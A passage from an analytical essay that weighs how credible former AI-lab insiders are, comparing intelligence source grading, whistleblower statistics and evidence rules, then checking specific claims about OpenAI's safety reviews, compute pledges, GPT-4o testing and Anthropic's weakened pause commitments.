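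In practice, people find this separation hard. Samet tested Army captains twice, two weeks apart, near the end of an intelligence course, and analysed the answers of 37 who attended both sessions and answered coherently. In one task, they saw a report's letter grade and estimated how likely the report was to have each number grade. If they had treated the grades as independent, their estimates would have been the same whatever the letter. Only ten captains answered that way, while the other 27 expected As to go with 1s, Bs with 2s and so on. Of the 37, 24 admitted that they couldn't truly make the two judgements independently.

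In another task, the captains had to decide which of two camps the enemy would attack when, for example, an A3 report named one and a C1 report named the other. About three times in four, they chose the camp named in the report with the better information grade. When they estimated how likely reports with each combination of grades were to be true, a drop of two letters lowered their estimate about as much as a drop of one number. On average, they gave an improbable story from a completely reliable source (A5) a 38% chance of being true, and a confirmed story from an unreliable source (E1) about 75%. They seem right to have trusted the confirmed story more.

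The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combinations but disagreed widely about what the grades meant. One took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance of being true, and another took it to mean 80%. "Possibly true" had the same spread. One officer could therefore grade a report C3 to mean it was weak, and the next could read that grade as fairly strong.

Samet also describes an earlier study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from an Army field exercise. Fewer than half carried both grades. Of those that did, 87% had matching grades (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and B2 alone accounted for 74%. B2 is an easy grade to give because it makes a report seem worth reading without committing the officer to much. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from their school's model answer about half the time when grading the information, but much less often when grading the source.

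These studies are old, and 16 of Samet's 37 captains had never used the scales on the job. But *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) still argues that such methods hide the subjectivity in an assessment when they should guide it, and proposes replacing rigid all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context. Samet preferred a single number for the chance that a report is true. That would fit easily into Bayes' rule, but a reader given only "60%" couldn't tell whether the doubt was about the source or the claim.

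A reader of resignation letters doesn't need the letter-and-digit ratings, but it is still worth asking the two questions, because the captains' mistake is easy to make. People who find a departing researcher likeable and brave will tend to find his predictions plausible, while people who think he is a crank will doubt that he attended the meeting he describes.

### An insider nobody checked

The best-known failure of this kind involved an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He had the right training, and he described the trucks, the site and a fatal accident. The Germans passed on what he said but would not let the Americans question him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated about a hundred of his reports without establishing whether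 he was telling the truth.

In February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, used Curveball's claims at the United Nations to argue that Iraq was hiding weapons. He described an eyewitness and three other sources, which sounded like solid corroboration. One of the three was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in 2002, but nobody had withdrawn his report. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the assessment of Iraq's mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on Curveball. Satellite pictures contradicted part of his story by showing a wall across the route he said the trucks used, but analysts explained the wall away as a possible trick. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in 2004, after the invasion, and withdrew his reporting. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made it up.

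Curveball reported detailed observations, which are usually the most useful evidence an insider can offer. But detail only counts in a witness's favour if somebody checks it and takes the result seriously. His access also misled people, because once they had confirmed that he was an engineer from the right country, they felt they had confirmed more. A former AI researcher's job title can mislead in the same way. Her employer can confirm that she worked on a model, but that doesn't establish whether anyone skipped its safety review.

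It would be unfair to treat Curveball as typical, though, because he is famous for being wrong and for the war that followed. Measuring how often insiders are right would require many accusations and an official way to settle each one.

### Whistleblowers and their results

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that courts dismissed or companies settled for small sums. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, the media and industry regulators for about 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, for 7%. In health care, where employees can often collect a reward, their share was 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign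 that the rewards had produced more frivolous suits.

So employees notice things that the professionals miss. But the 17% doesn't show how often there turns out to be a fraud when an employee alleges one, which is what someone reading an accusation needs to know. The researchers began with probable frauds, after removing the weak cases, and asked who had revealed them.

Official statistics on lawsuits get somewhat closer. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, and the Justice Department then decides whether to take over the case. A successful whistleblower usually keeps 15% to 25% of the money if the department joins and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. In fiscal year 2024, whistleblowers filed 979 such suits, then a record, and suits of this kind brought in more than $2.4 billion. The department has historically joined at most about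 a quarter of them. In its older counts, more than nine in ten of the suits it joined recovered money, compared with fewer than one in ten of those it declined.

The enormous gap doesn't show that the declined whistleblowers were wrong, because the department picks the strong cases and also strengthens them with investigators and money. Some whistleblowers with a true story drop the case when they learn they will have to pay for it themselves. A company that settles usually doesn't admit anything, so a recovery is weaker evidence than a finding that the accusation was true. If the older rates still hold, between a fifth and a third of all these suits succeed. The share of accusations that are honest and accurate could be well above that or, less probably, below it.

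The SEC's figures are even easier to misread. In fiscal year 2024 it received 24,980 tips and paid about $255 million to 47 people. That is one award for roughly every 530 tips, but two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips between them, and awards tend to be for tips from earlier years. To qualify, a whistleblower must provide original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties above $1 million. Many accurate tips will fail that test because the fraud was small, the staff already knew, or the SEC had no time to pursue it.

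A reader can't use any of these rates to judge how far to trust an insider's forecast. A billing fraud has already happened by the time someone reports it, and the whistleblower can tell investigators which invoices to subpoena. No document can establish the year in which AI will surpass people, so a subpoena would turn up only more forecasts. The law also defines fraud in advance, which forecasters often fail to do for superintelligence. Finally, these programmes pay for claims that succeed, so a person with a weak story has some reason not to file one. A forecaster who gets attention today for a prediction about 2035 has no such reason to hold back.

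The rates don't transfer neatly to observations inside AI labs either, because many of the practices former staff complain about are legal, so neither programme would have a case to pursue. But it is reasonable to conclude from this research that insiders can be well worth listening to about events in their own workplace, and that the first step after listening is to look for supporting documents.

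### One sentence from Coxon

Coxon's sentence about many executives and senior researchers, which Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes in full, is a good test of these rules. It claims both that these people are afraid, since he hears them "express fear privately", and that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible".

Someone suing Anthropic might want to use the sentence as evidence. The post would be hearsay if offered to prove that its claims are true. The rule about employees' statements wouldn't cover it because Coxon wrote it after resigning, and the exception for statements against interest wouldn't apply because he is available to testify. He would have to testify in person, and could then repeat what he had heard, since he has personal knowledge of the conversations. If an Anthropic executive had told him that the company's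 models frightened her, the rule about employees' statements would probably make her words admissible against Anthropic, because the risk of the models is within the scope of her job. A separate exception, Rule 803(3), covers statements about a speaker's own current state of mind, such as fear. In a suit against Anthropic, the rule about employees' statements wouldn't cover remarks by OpenAI executives, and Coxon didn't specify in the sentence who worked where.

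A judge would also make him be specific. Instead of saying that "many executives" "express fear", he would have to identify particular people and occasions, and either quote what they said or describe how they seemed. His statement that they choose their words "to sound sensible" is about motive, so the other side's lawyer would object unless he could say what he had seen or heard to support it. Even if all of this went smoothly, the jury would have good evidence that some executives are afraid, but very little that their fear is justified.

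An intelligence officer would have to give Coxon an F for reliability because he has no record as a source. Confirming that he worked at both companies doesn't give him one. The grade for his information depends on the claim, and there is some evidence to base it on.

Much of it concerns employees. Isaac and Conger, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, quote a staff group chat seen by *The New York Times*, in which one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". This strongly supports the view that such talk was common, because the employee was writing to colleagues and not the public. But they don't identify the sender of either message they quote as an executive. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) is a longer version of the same report, which draws on a dozen employees at several companies, so the two articles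 count as one source. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, counts two current Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, may well be one of those two. He replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). His reply is direct evidence of what one senior researcher believes. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted just hours before Coxon's thread that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Clark's post is useful because he couldn't have been echoing Coxon's thread, but he said he wasn't sure, and doubts about speed are milder than a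 fear of extinction.

The claim that senior people are afraid therefore deserves about a 2, probably true. The claim that they hide it deserves a 3 at best. Hubinger and Clark both spoke in public, so neither is an example of someone who admits fear only in private. Coxon himself told Axios that serious leaders in the industry are on record as expecting the potential for human extinction. He could still be right that they sound more alarmed in private, but showing this would require comparing public and private statements by the same person from about the same time, and nobody has published such a pair.

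If a second person who was in one of those conversations remembered it the same way without first talking to Coxon, the claim about fear would approach a 1 for that executive. A message written at the time would be stronger evidence, because nobody could have shaped it to fit the thread. Coxon's own letter grade would improve only slowly, as more of his statements were checked and found true.

A whistleblower programme would be unlikely to pursue the sentence as it stands, because being frightened is not an offence. That might change if a company preparing to go public told investors something about its risks that its executives did not believe. The Irish Times reports that both companies plan to go public within the next year, so the gap between public and private statements may eventually matter more to the SEC than to most readers of the thread.

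### Shared standards, different thresholds

People in all three fields begin by asking how the insider knows. They also look for evidence beyond the insider's own account, such as a document or a second witness who didn't get the story from the first. If the insider has a personal stake, they examine the claim more closely but don't dismiss it. The False Claims Act deliberately gives whistleblowers a financial stake, on the theory that someone who wants money and has evidence is more useful than a disinterested person who has none.

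Courts, intelligence services and whistleblower programmes treat secondhand reports differently. Intelligence officers routinely use them, giving them less weight when needed. Fraud investigators will start from one if it leads to better evidence. Judges keep many of them from the jury. Intelligence officers also treat a source's record as the most important thing to know about her, while judges generally exclude a witness's history, apart from some evidence about her honesty. The court's approach is easier to apply to a former employee making her first public claim, because she has no record to consult.

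These groups differ most in how much evidence they need, because they act on it in different ways. An investigator who opens a file on a false tip loses some time, so a plausible account from someone with the right access is enough. A civil jury can order a company to pay damages, so it usually needs to find the claim more likely true than false. Powell's audience was deciding about a war, which called for stronger evidence still. Readers can therefore reasonably think that Coxon's sentence justifies asking executives, on the record, what they tell their colleagues, but falls well short of proving that any particular executive has misled the public.

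## Does the record bear out what they said about internal safety practice?

Former OpenAI staff have made several specific accusations about how the company reviewed its models and what it spent on safety. The best-known date from 2024, so there has been time for the companies to answer, for documents to come out and for some of the people involved to testify under oath. These claims are therefore much easier to judge than anything in Coxon's thread.

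The strongest confirmation of an accusation comes from a document written at the time or from someone with a reason to deny it. Support from other insiders alone is worth less. Some claims remain disputed because the company denies them and neither side has produced the records. Others can't be checked, usually because they concern a private conversation or an intention. A single accusation often contains two or three claims that deserve different verdicts, but journalists tend to give one verdict for all of them.

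### Bing in India

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. That June, he told *The New York Times*, among other complaints, that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, had tested GPT-4 on users in India before the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board approved it. Microsoft had written in its *UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, that the board reviewed powerful models before their first release, and that the process had been used on several models, "including GPT-4". This may well have been true, since a review after the India test would still count, but a British official reading the response would not have learned from it that members of the public might have used GPT-4 before the board approved it.

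Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have had firsthand knowledge of the test. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* relayed the Times report as saying that some employees believed Microsoft was testing the unreleased model. A judge applying the personal-knowledge rule would probably have excluded his claim. But the claim named a company, a country, a model and a board, all of which Microsoft could check.

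Outsiders had a hint of this by 23 November 2022, when a user called Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) described the post three months later, when users of the new Bing search engine were getting similar replies, though it could not confirm that Gupta's were authentic. By then Microsoft had acknowledged the tests in India, but not which model it had used. Semafor reported that February that Microsoft said the tests relied on "earlier models", a phrase vague enough to include an early version of GPT-4.

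In June 2024 Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw told the Times that GPT-4 had played no part in the Indian tests. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had, after *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman in April 2026. The timing is less certain than the confirmation, because *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book that already treats the GPT-4 test as a fact. Whenever it came, the reversal is strong evidence for the claim, because Microsoft had denied it and gained nothing by changing its story.

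Microsoft confirmed which model was involved, but the evidence that approval was missing comes from people at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell testified in May 2026 that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* that the required review "just was kind of completely ignored". AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *thezvi* post *OpenAI #16* quotes this passage and another in which an employee took Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India.

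Campbell, Hilton and the employee in the corridor all worked at OpenAI, so they may have learned of the breach from the same internal discussion. They were still in a better position to know about it than Kokotajlo's readers, and Campbell was under oath. Microsoft's statement to the British government comes closest to contradicting the claim, but it is compatible with a late review. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore well supported for something he heard from other people.

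What Altman knew is harder to establish. Hagey and *The New Yorker* both fault him for not telling the directors about the test, but he could have told them only if he knew about it. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test, and also that OpenAI's leaders didn't learn of it at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from people below them. Altman had spent hours briefing the directors at the meeting that McCauley was leaving, and at least one employee knew about the test by then, so it would be a little surprising if he didn't. But that is a guess, and nobody has produced a message showing that he knew.

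The breach doesn't seem to have been dangerous. Campbell said that the model itself posed no huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent, because OpenAI would need reliable procedures as the technology became more powerful. The companies had agreed to review models before any "downstream deployment", and testing one on Bing users in India looks like exactly that. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Microsoft vice-president, Yusuf Mehdi, taking a different attitude. He told Axios in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". That is a sensible view of a search engine, and it might explain why somebody at Microsoft thought a test in one country hardly counted as a release. Mowshowitz argues that the test also did lasting harm, because text about Sydney ended up in later models' training data.

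### GPT-4 Turbo is a separate dispute

Some coverage of the 2026 trial links another accusation to this one. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report, McCauley testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had wrongly cited OpenAI's legal department as saying GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review before "its launch in India".

That can't be right as it stands. The Indian test happened in 2022 and used an early version of GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 Turbo is a later model that OpenAI was preparing to release in 2023. Microsoft ran the Indian test, while the accusation about Turbo concerns something Altman told a colleague. The same article later says that Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law, about Microsoft testing a version of GPT-4 without a review. Piedmont Exedra's report on the same day in court says the lawyer asked Schizer about Turbo,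 with no mention of India. Musk's legal team therefore seems to have treated the two as separate complaints.

Either the reporter or McCauley herself may have merged them. Piedmont Exedra describes her as nervous and at times halting, and she was recalling events from several years earlier. Settling this would require the transcript of her deposition. Until someone checks it, "GPT-4 Turbo in India" is best left out of any list of what OpenAI did wrong.

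The accusation about Turbo is serious even without India. Turbo was the model Murati meant when she testified about Altman's claim that the lawyers had cleared a model, and she had checked with the lawyers at the time. According to the memos that Ilya Sutskever sent to fellow directors in 2023, she asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, on Slack, and he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Kwon is still an executive at OpenAI, so the message comes from the company's own side, and he wrote it before a lawsuit gave anyone a reason to slant their account. A representative of OpenAI has since said the matter was "not a big deal", which disputes its importance but not the facts.

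Kwon's message is stronger evidence here than the number of people who tell the story. Murati gave Sutskever material for his memos, and McCauley received the memos, so all three could easily be passing on one account. If so, McCauley's deposition adds almost nothing to Murati's. Kwon is a different source, and he had no obvious reason to help Murati.

His message does allow for an innocent explanation. "Impression" is a mild word, and Altman might have misunderstood an earlier conversation with a lawyer. Murati's view that Altman wasn't telling the truth carries weight because she worked closely with him, but she couldn't know what he remembered. The exchange also doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review. Musk's lawyer told Schizer that he intended to prove this, and Schizer gave his opinion on the assumption that it was true. A reader skimming the court reports could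 easily mistake that assumption for testimony.

A third dispute, from the same period as the Indian test, also involves the safety board. In December 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved several contentious additions to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, there were three, and Helen Toner later learned, by asking for the paperwork, that the board had approved only one. Of the other two, one would have let customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for a particular task, and the other would have used it as a personal assistant. Toner's account is more credible because she checked the paperwork, as a director should. But the papers aren't public, so outsiders have to rely on her and her colleagues. The employee told McCauley about India after this same meeting, which may help explain why people mix these stories up.

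The word "board" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the company's directors or the group that reviewed models. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for one of Musk's companies, testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. She was talking about what the directors knew, which doesn't show whether ChatGPT had passed safety review. OpenAI could have completed every review without telling them about the release.

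### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team that would work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning specialised chips and machine time. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he complained publicly that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. As one of the team's leaders, he was in a very good position to know whether it was short of chips.

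Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told *The New Yorker*, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that the team actually received between one and two percent of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of it was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI broke the commitment, which had been key to recruiting many people, in an interview summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, so he had a grievance, but his account agrees with those of colleagues who left in other ways.

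The two percentages are shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the four insiders gave a share of all the compute the company had. As OpenAI acquired more chips, the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total. If its compute had doubled, 10% of the new total would have been enough to keep the promise. For 2% to be enough, the total would have had to grow tenfold, and for 1%, twentyfold. The team lasted about ten months, and tenfold growth in that time would have been extraordinary. If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the promise was larger still.

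The announcement gave the team four years to solve its problem, but OpenAI broke up the team in the first year. That weakens a better argument the company could make, which is that most of the compute was still to come.

When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This is the most damaging detail because, if she said it, a senior executive effectively admitted that the company had made a promise it couldn't keep. It would be easy to ask her, since she has left OpenAI and has already answered questions under oath about other conversations from that period.

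OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept the better hardware for work that made money, but its denial includes no figures. The company must have records of which teams used which machines, and a single chart could show that the insiders were wrong. Other insiders strongly support Leike's complaint, but no document or admission from the company confirms it.

The evidence doesn't establish Mowshowitz's further conclusion that "Superalignment Was Always Fake". Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool", but it could have served that purpose even if the people who made it meant it. If they meant it but put paying customers first six months later, the pledge would have looked much the same to the team as one they never intended to keep.

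### Nine days for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and in July *The Washington Post* reported complaints that the company had rushed the model's safety tests. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* repeated the detail that got the most attention, an anonymous source's statement that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Fortune (2024) later reported that staff had nine days for the tests.

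The party is poor evidence, because companies book venues in advance and can cancel them. The nine days matter much more, and OpenAI's own account partly confirms that time was short. In the version of the article that Sun Journal carried, a company representative said he had realised that the timing would be tight. In April he agreed with Murati and other leaders on a "fallback plan", under which OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. Weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so that it could start testing "the moment we have the model". It also arranged for human evaluators in different cities to stand by, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

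A company makes these preparations when it expects the final model to arrive very close to the launch date. Both sides therefore agree that there was little time. They disagree about whether the rehearsals made up for it and about how the pressure felt. The representative described the team as having the full support of top executives.

The fallback plan was a good idea, provided that somebody could use it. OpenAI had nine days, with a launch already scheduled. In that time, staff had to run the tests, understand the results and send a scorecard to the Safety Advisory Group, a new body that advised the company's leaders on risk, and the leaders then had to decide. It would help to know what result would have triggered the plan and whether anyone had written that down beforehand.

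OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, its public account of the tests, in August 2024, about three months after the launch. According to the card, outside testers worked with successive versions of the model from early March to late June, so the nine days were only part of the testing. OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium because of how persuasive its writing could be, and the company's rules allowed it to release a medium-risk model. This evidence favors OpenAI, and it is wrong to call GPT-4o untested. But a hurried test could also have produced a medium rating, so the card doesn't show whether the staff had enough time in May.

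In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a more general complaint, that people testing OpenAI's models now got days rather than the months they once had. The company answered that automation had made its tests faster. Here, too, it accepted that testing took less time but disputed what that implied. Cutting corners and improving the tools would both shorten the schedule, so the number of days can't settle the argument. It would help to know how many planned tests the staff dropped. A former tester could report that from memory without revealing how any of the tests worked.

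### Two teams and two closing dates

Nobody disputes that OpenAI closed both teams Campbell talked about in court. Superalignment ended in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. Two weeks later, Holmes discussed the reorganisation in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. The AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked on preparing the world for very powerful AI, lasted until October. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced as he left that OpenAI was disbanding it, and Fortune reported the news on 24 October.

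Yet Piedmont Exedra reports that Campbell learned "at the end of 2024" that OpenAI was going to dissolve her team and would also disband Superalignment. That date is a little late for her team and about half a year late for Superalignment. A lawyer for OpenAI could use the discrepancy to challenge her reliability, since a witness who gets the order of events wrong may have got other things wrong.

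The reporter probably made the mistake. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* says that OpenAI eliminated both teams but doesn't say when. NeuronFeed's summary of the court coverage says that Campbell left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded her team "alongside" the other, but it doesn't give a month either. If Campbell told the jury that both teams were gone by the time she left, which is true, a reporter taking notes could easily have attached one date to both. Piedmont Exedra also calls GPT-4 Turbo "ChatGPT-4 Turbo", which suggests its reporter wasn't careful about such details. Without the transcript, this is only the more likely explanation. The Business Insider article has a different problem, since it says that OpenAI had both teams when Campbell arrived in 2021, two years before OpenAI announced Superalignment.

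The effect of the closures is a matter of opinion, though there is some evidence. Brundage said that OpenAI was distributing his staff among other teams, and that the people studying economics would work under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Moving safety researchers closer to the people who build products could be an improvement, since a separate team is easy to ignore. But Campbell testified that about half of her colleagues left rather than take another job at the company, and that she left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. With that many people gone, some of the team's work has probably been lost too. OpenAI could address this concern by naming the people who now do the work and publishing what they produce.

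Campbell, who testified for Musk, also gave OpenAI some credit. She said its approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. In 2023 she had signed the letter asking for Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted less. These answers make her more believable, because a witness who only wanted to hurt OpenAI would have avoided them.

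Some complaints can't be checked. Kokotajlo told the Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but nothing much changed. Mowshowitz reads this as typical of Altman. The description resembles what Murati said about Altman, which gives it some support. But unless Kokotajlo or Altman kept notes, the only record of the conversation is their memories. Whether anything "much" changed also depends on how much change Kokotajlo was hoping for. In the statement he posted that June, he wrote that he had joined OpenAI expecting it to invest far more in safety research as its systems improved.

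### The cases side by side

| Claim | Company's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | Confirmed by an adverse party |
| The Deployment Safety Board had not yet approved that test | Microsoft told the British government that GPT-4 went through review, with no date | Supported by other insiders only, one of them under oath |
| Altman knew of the test and kept it from the directors | Accounts conflict on what OpenAI's leaders knew | Uncheckable so far |
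| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review | "Not a big deal" | Confirmed by Kwon's message, though it doesn't show that Altman lied |
| Altman overstated which GPT-4 features had approval | No answer on record here | Supported by other insiders only |
| Superalignment never got its 20% | OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work | Supported by other insiders only |
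| Staff had very little time to test GPT-4o | OpenAI agreed that the timing was tight | Confirmed by an adverse party |
| The GPT-4o tests were inadequate | OpenAI points to rehearsals and a fallback plan | Disputed |
| OpenAI closed both long-term safety teams | OpenAI moved the staff to other teams | Confirmed |
| Altman agreed to "pivot to safety" and didn't | None needed to reach a verdict | Uncheckable |

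The share of confirmed rows shouldn't be read as an accuracy rate for former staff, because these cases were chosen for their prominence and all concern one company. Newspapers and trial lawyers are more likely to take up an accusation backed by a document, and a weak accusation is more likely to disappear before anyone refutes it. Both effects raise the share of confirmed claims. But some accurate complaints must have stayed inside the company, so the overall error could run in either direction. The count also depends on how the accusations are divided, since India alone takes up three rows.

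## Does the record bear out what they said about racing?

A company's own files can usually show whether it skipped a review, because that is a single event. The accusation that AI companies are racing is harder to check because it concerns their motives as well as their speed. People who make it also tend to treat three claims as one, though any of them could be true without the others.

One claim is that the companies loosened their safety commitments and gave their rivals as the reason. Anyone can check this by comparing old and new versions of a policy and reading how the company explained the change. Rules that stayed as strict as before would count against the claim, as would a rule the company dropped for an unrelated reason, such as a test no longer measuring anything.

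Former staff also say that the companies sped up because of each other. The best evidence would be a message showing that somebody brought a launch forward, or cut a test short, because of what a competitor was about to do. Fast progress is weak evidence, since a company can speed up because its tools got better. If a company slowed down while its rivals carried on, that would be good evidence against the claim.

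Former staff also said that leaders believed they had to win. What leaders say to each other is much better evidence about this than their public statements, which are only weak evidence. If leaders gave up a lead they could have kept, that would count against the claim.

### Zarkesh's argument

Among former staff, Zarkesh gives the fullest account of how a careful company could end up racing. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training models to operate computers, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He published his letter on 26 November 2026, about three months after leaving, and updated it on 1 December.

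Zarkesh begins by saying that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares immensely about the world. But he argues that people who believe their company is the one most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They can then more easily defend compromises on safety, on the grounds that falling behind would leave somebody worse in charge. His more original point is that if the case for speed depends on competitors being untrustworthy, employees have a reason to go on thinking badly of them, because a kinder view would make their own work harder to justify. Zarkesh says he didn't see how much he had reasoned this way himself until he left.

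His claim about motive is plausible, but he supports it with very little that he saw. The closest he comes to an observation is his remark about "how high the bar seemed to be" for decisions that might make Anthropic lose its position. A team leader could well have watched managers make such decisions. One example, including the safer option that was rejected and the reason given, would be stronger evidence than the rest of his argument.

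The argument also can't show that Anthropic is wrong about its rivals, because a belief can be both convenient and true. Kwon's message about GPT-4 Turbo gives anyone at Anthropic a reasonable basis for doubting what Altman says. Zarkesh largely concedes this. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site that relayed Business Insider's report on the letter, he wrote that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI has historical causes and that OpenAI's carelessness had frightened him too, though he now thinks he was prejudiced against Altman. People who resign can hold convenient beliefs too, since someone who has given up a job has some motive to conclude that he was right to. Zarkesh's doubts hardened over three months of conversations outside the company.

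### Promises about stopping

Zarkesh's most important factual claim, that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, is correct. He cites an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The change is easier to see with Anthropic's and OpenAI's main policies side by side. OpenAI's Charter is a statement of principles from 2018. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the safeguards its models require. Its first version was published in September 2023 and version 3.0 in February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards for them, and its current clause on rivals dates from an April 2025 revision.

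| Document | On stopping | On rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Charter (2018) | OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to AGI first | OpenAI worries about a late "competitive race" that leaves no time for precautions |
| RSP, first version (2023) | Anthropic will "pause the scaling" of its models if its safety measures can't keep up | Anthropic might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a "rogue state" building AI so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent |
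| Preparedness Framework (2025) | OpenAI will hold back highly capable models until it has sufficient safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| RSP 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what others do | Anthropic will not pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor |

The last row is based on Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason, as The Straits Times summarised it, was that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. Racing includes taking less care because of a rival, so Anthropic has described and defended a policy of racing in certain circumstances. The defence may be right. Either way, a reader can establish that the company weakened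 a commitment and gave competition as the reason without relying on Zarkesh or any other insider.

The first version was already conditional, with an exception for reckless outsiders. But Anthropic was then imagining something like a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe, while the current exception covers an ordinary competitor who is close behind. Withdrawing a promise is also different from breaking one, and someone at Anthropic could reasonably say that dropping a pledge is more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it when the time comes. That defence concedes a lot, though, because it assumes the company would have ignored the pledge.

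OpenAI's record on this point is more ambiguous. When it announced the 2025 framework, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival behaved less carefully. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that this didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI has not publicly announced using the clause, so this is permission to loosen its requirements, not an example of loosening them. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because safeguards can be more protective than those of the least careful lab in the industry and still not be very protective.

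The Charter clause has had no visible effect. OpenAI described a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left itself to judge whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help. Anthropic would presumably consider itself careful enough, but OpenAI has continued to compete with it.

Zarkesh's other example of a safety policy being abandoned concerns zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI company keeps no record of what a customer types or what the model answers. This protects businesses' confidential information but makes misuse harder to detect afterwards. He writes that Anthropic decided to drop the arrangement and then reversed that decision, and he links to a report in the trade publication CX Today. He blames competitive pressure, which is plausible if large customers threatened to go elsewhere. But customers would dislike having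 their data kept even if Anthropic had no rivals, and protecting their privacy is a decent reason for the reversal on its own. Confirming his reading would require the messages in which Anthropic's leaders discussed the reversal.

He also says Anthropic's strategy changed over a longer period. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models more able). It then decided to stay near the frontier (the most capable models anyone has) without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He calls himself an early employee, but the company was more than three years old when he joined, so he must have learned the earliest part of this history from others.

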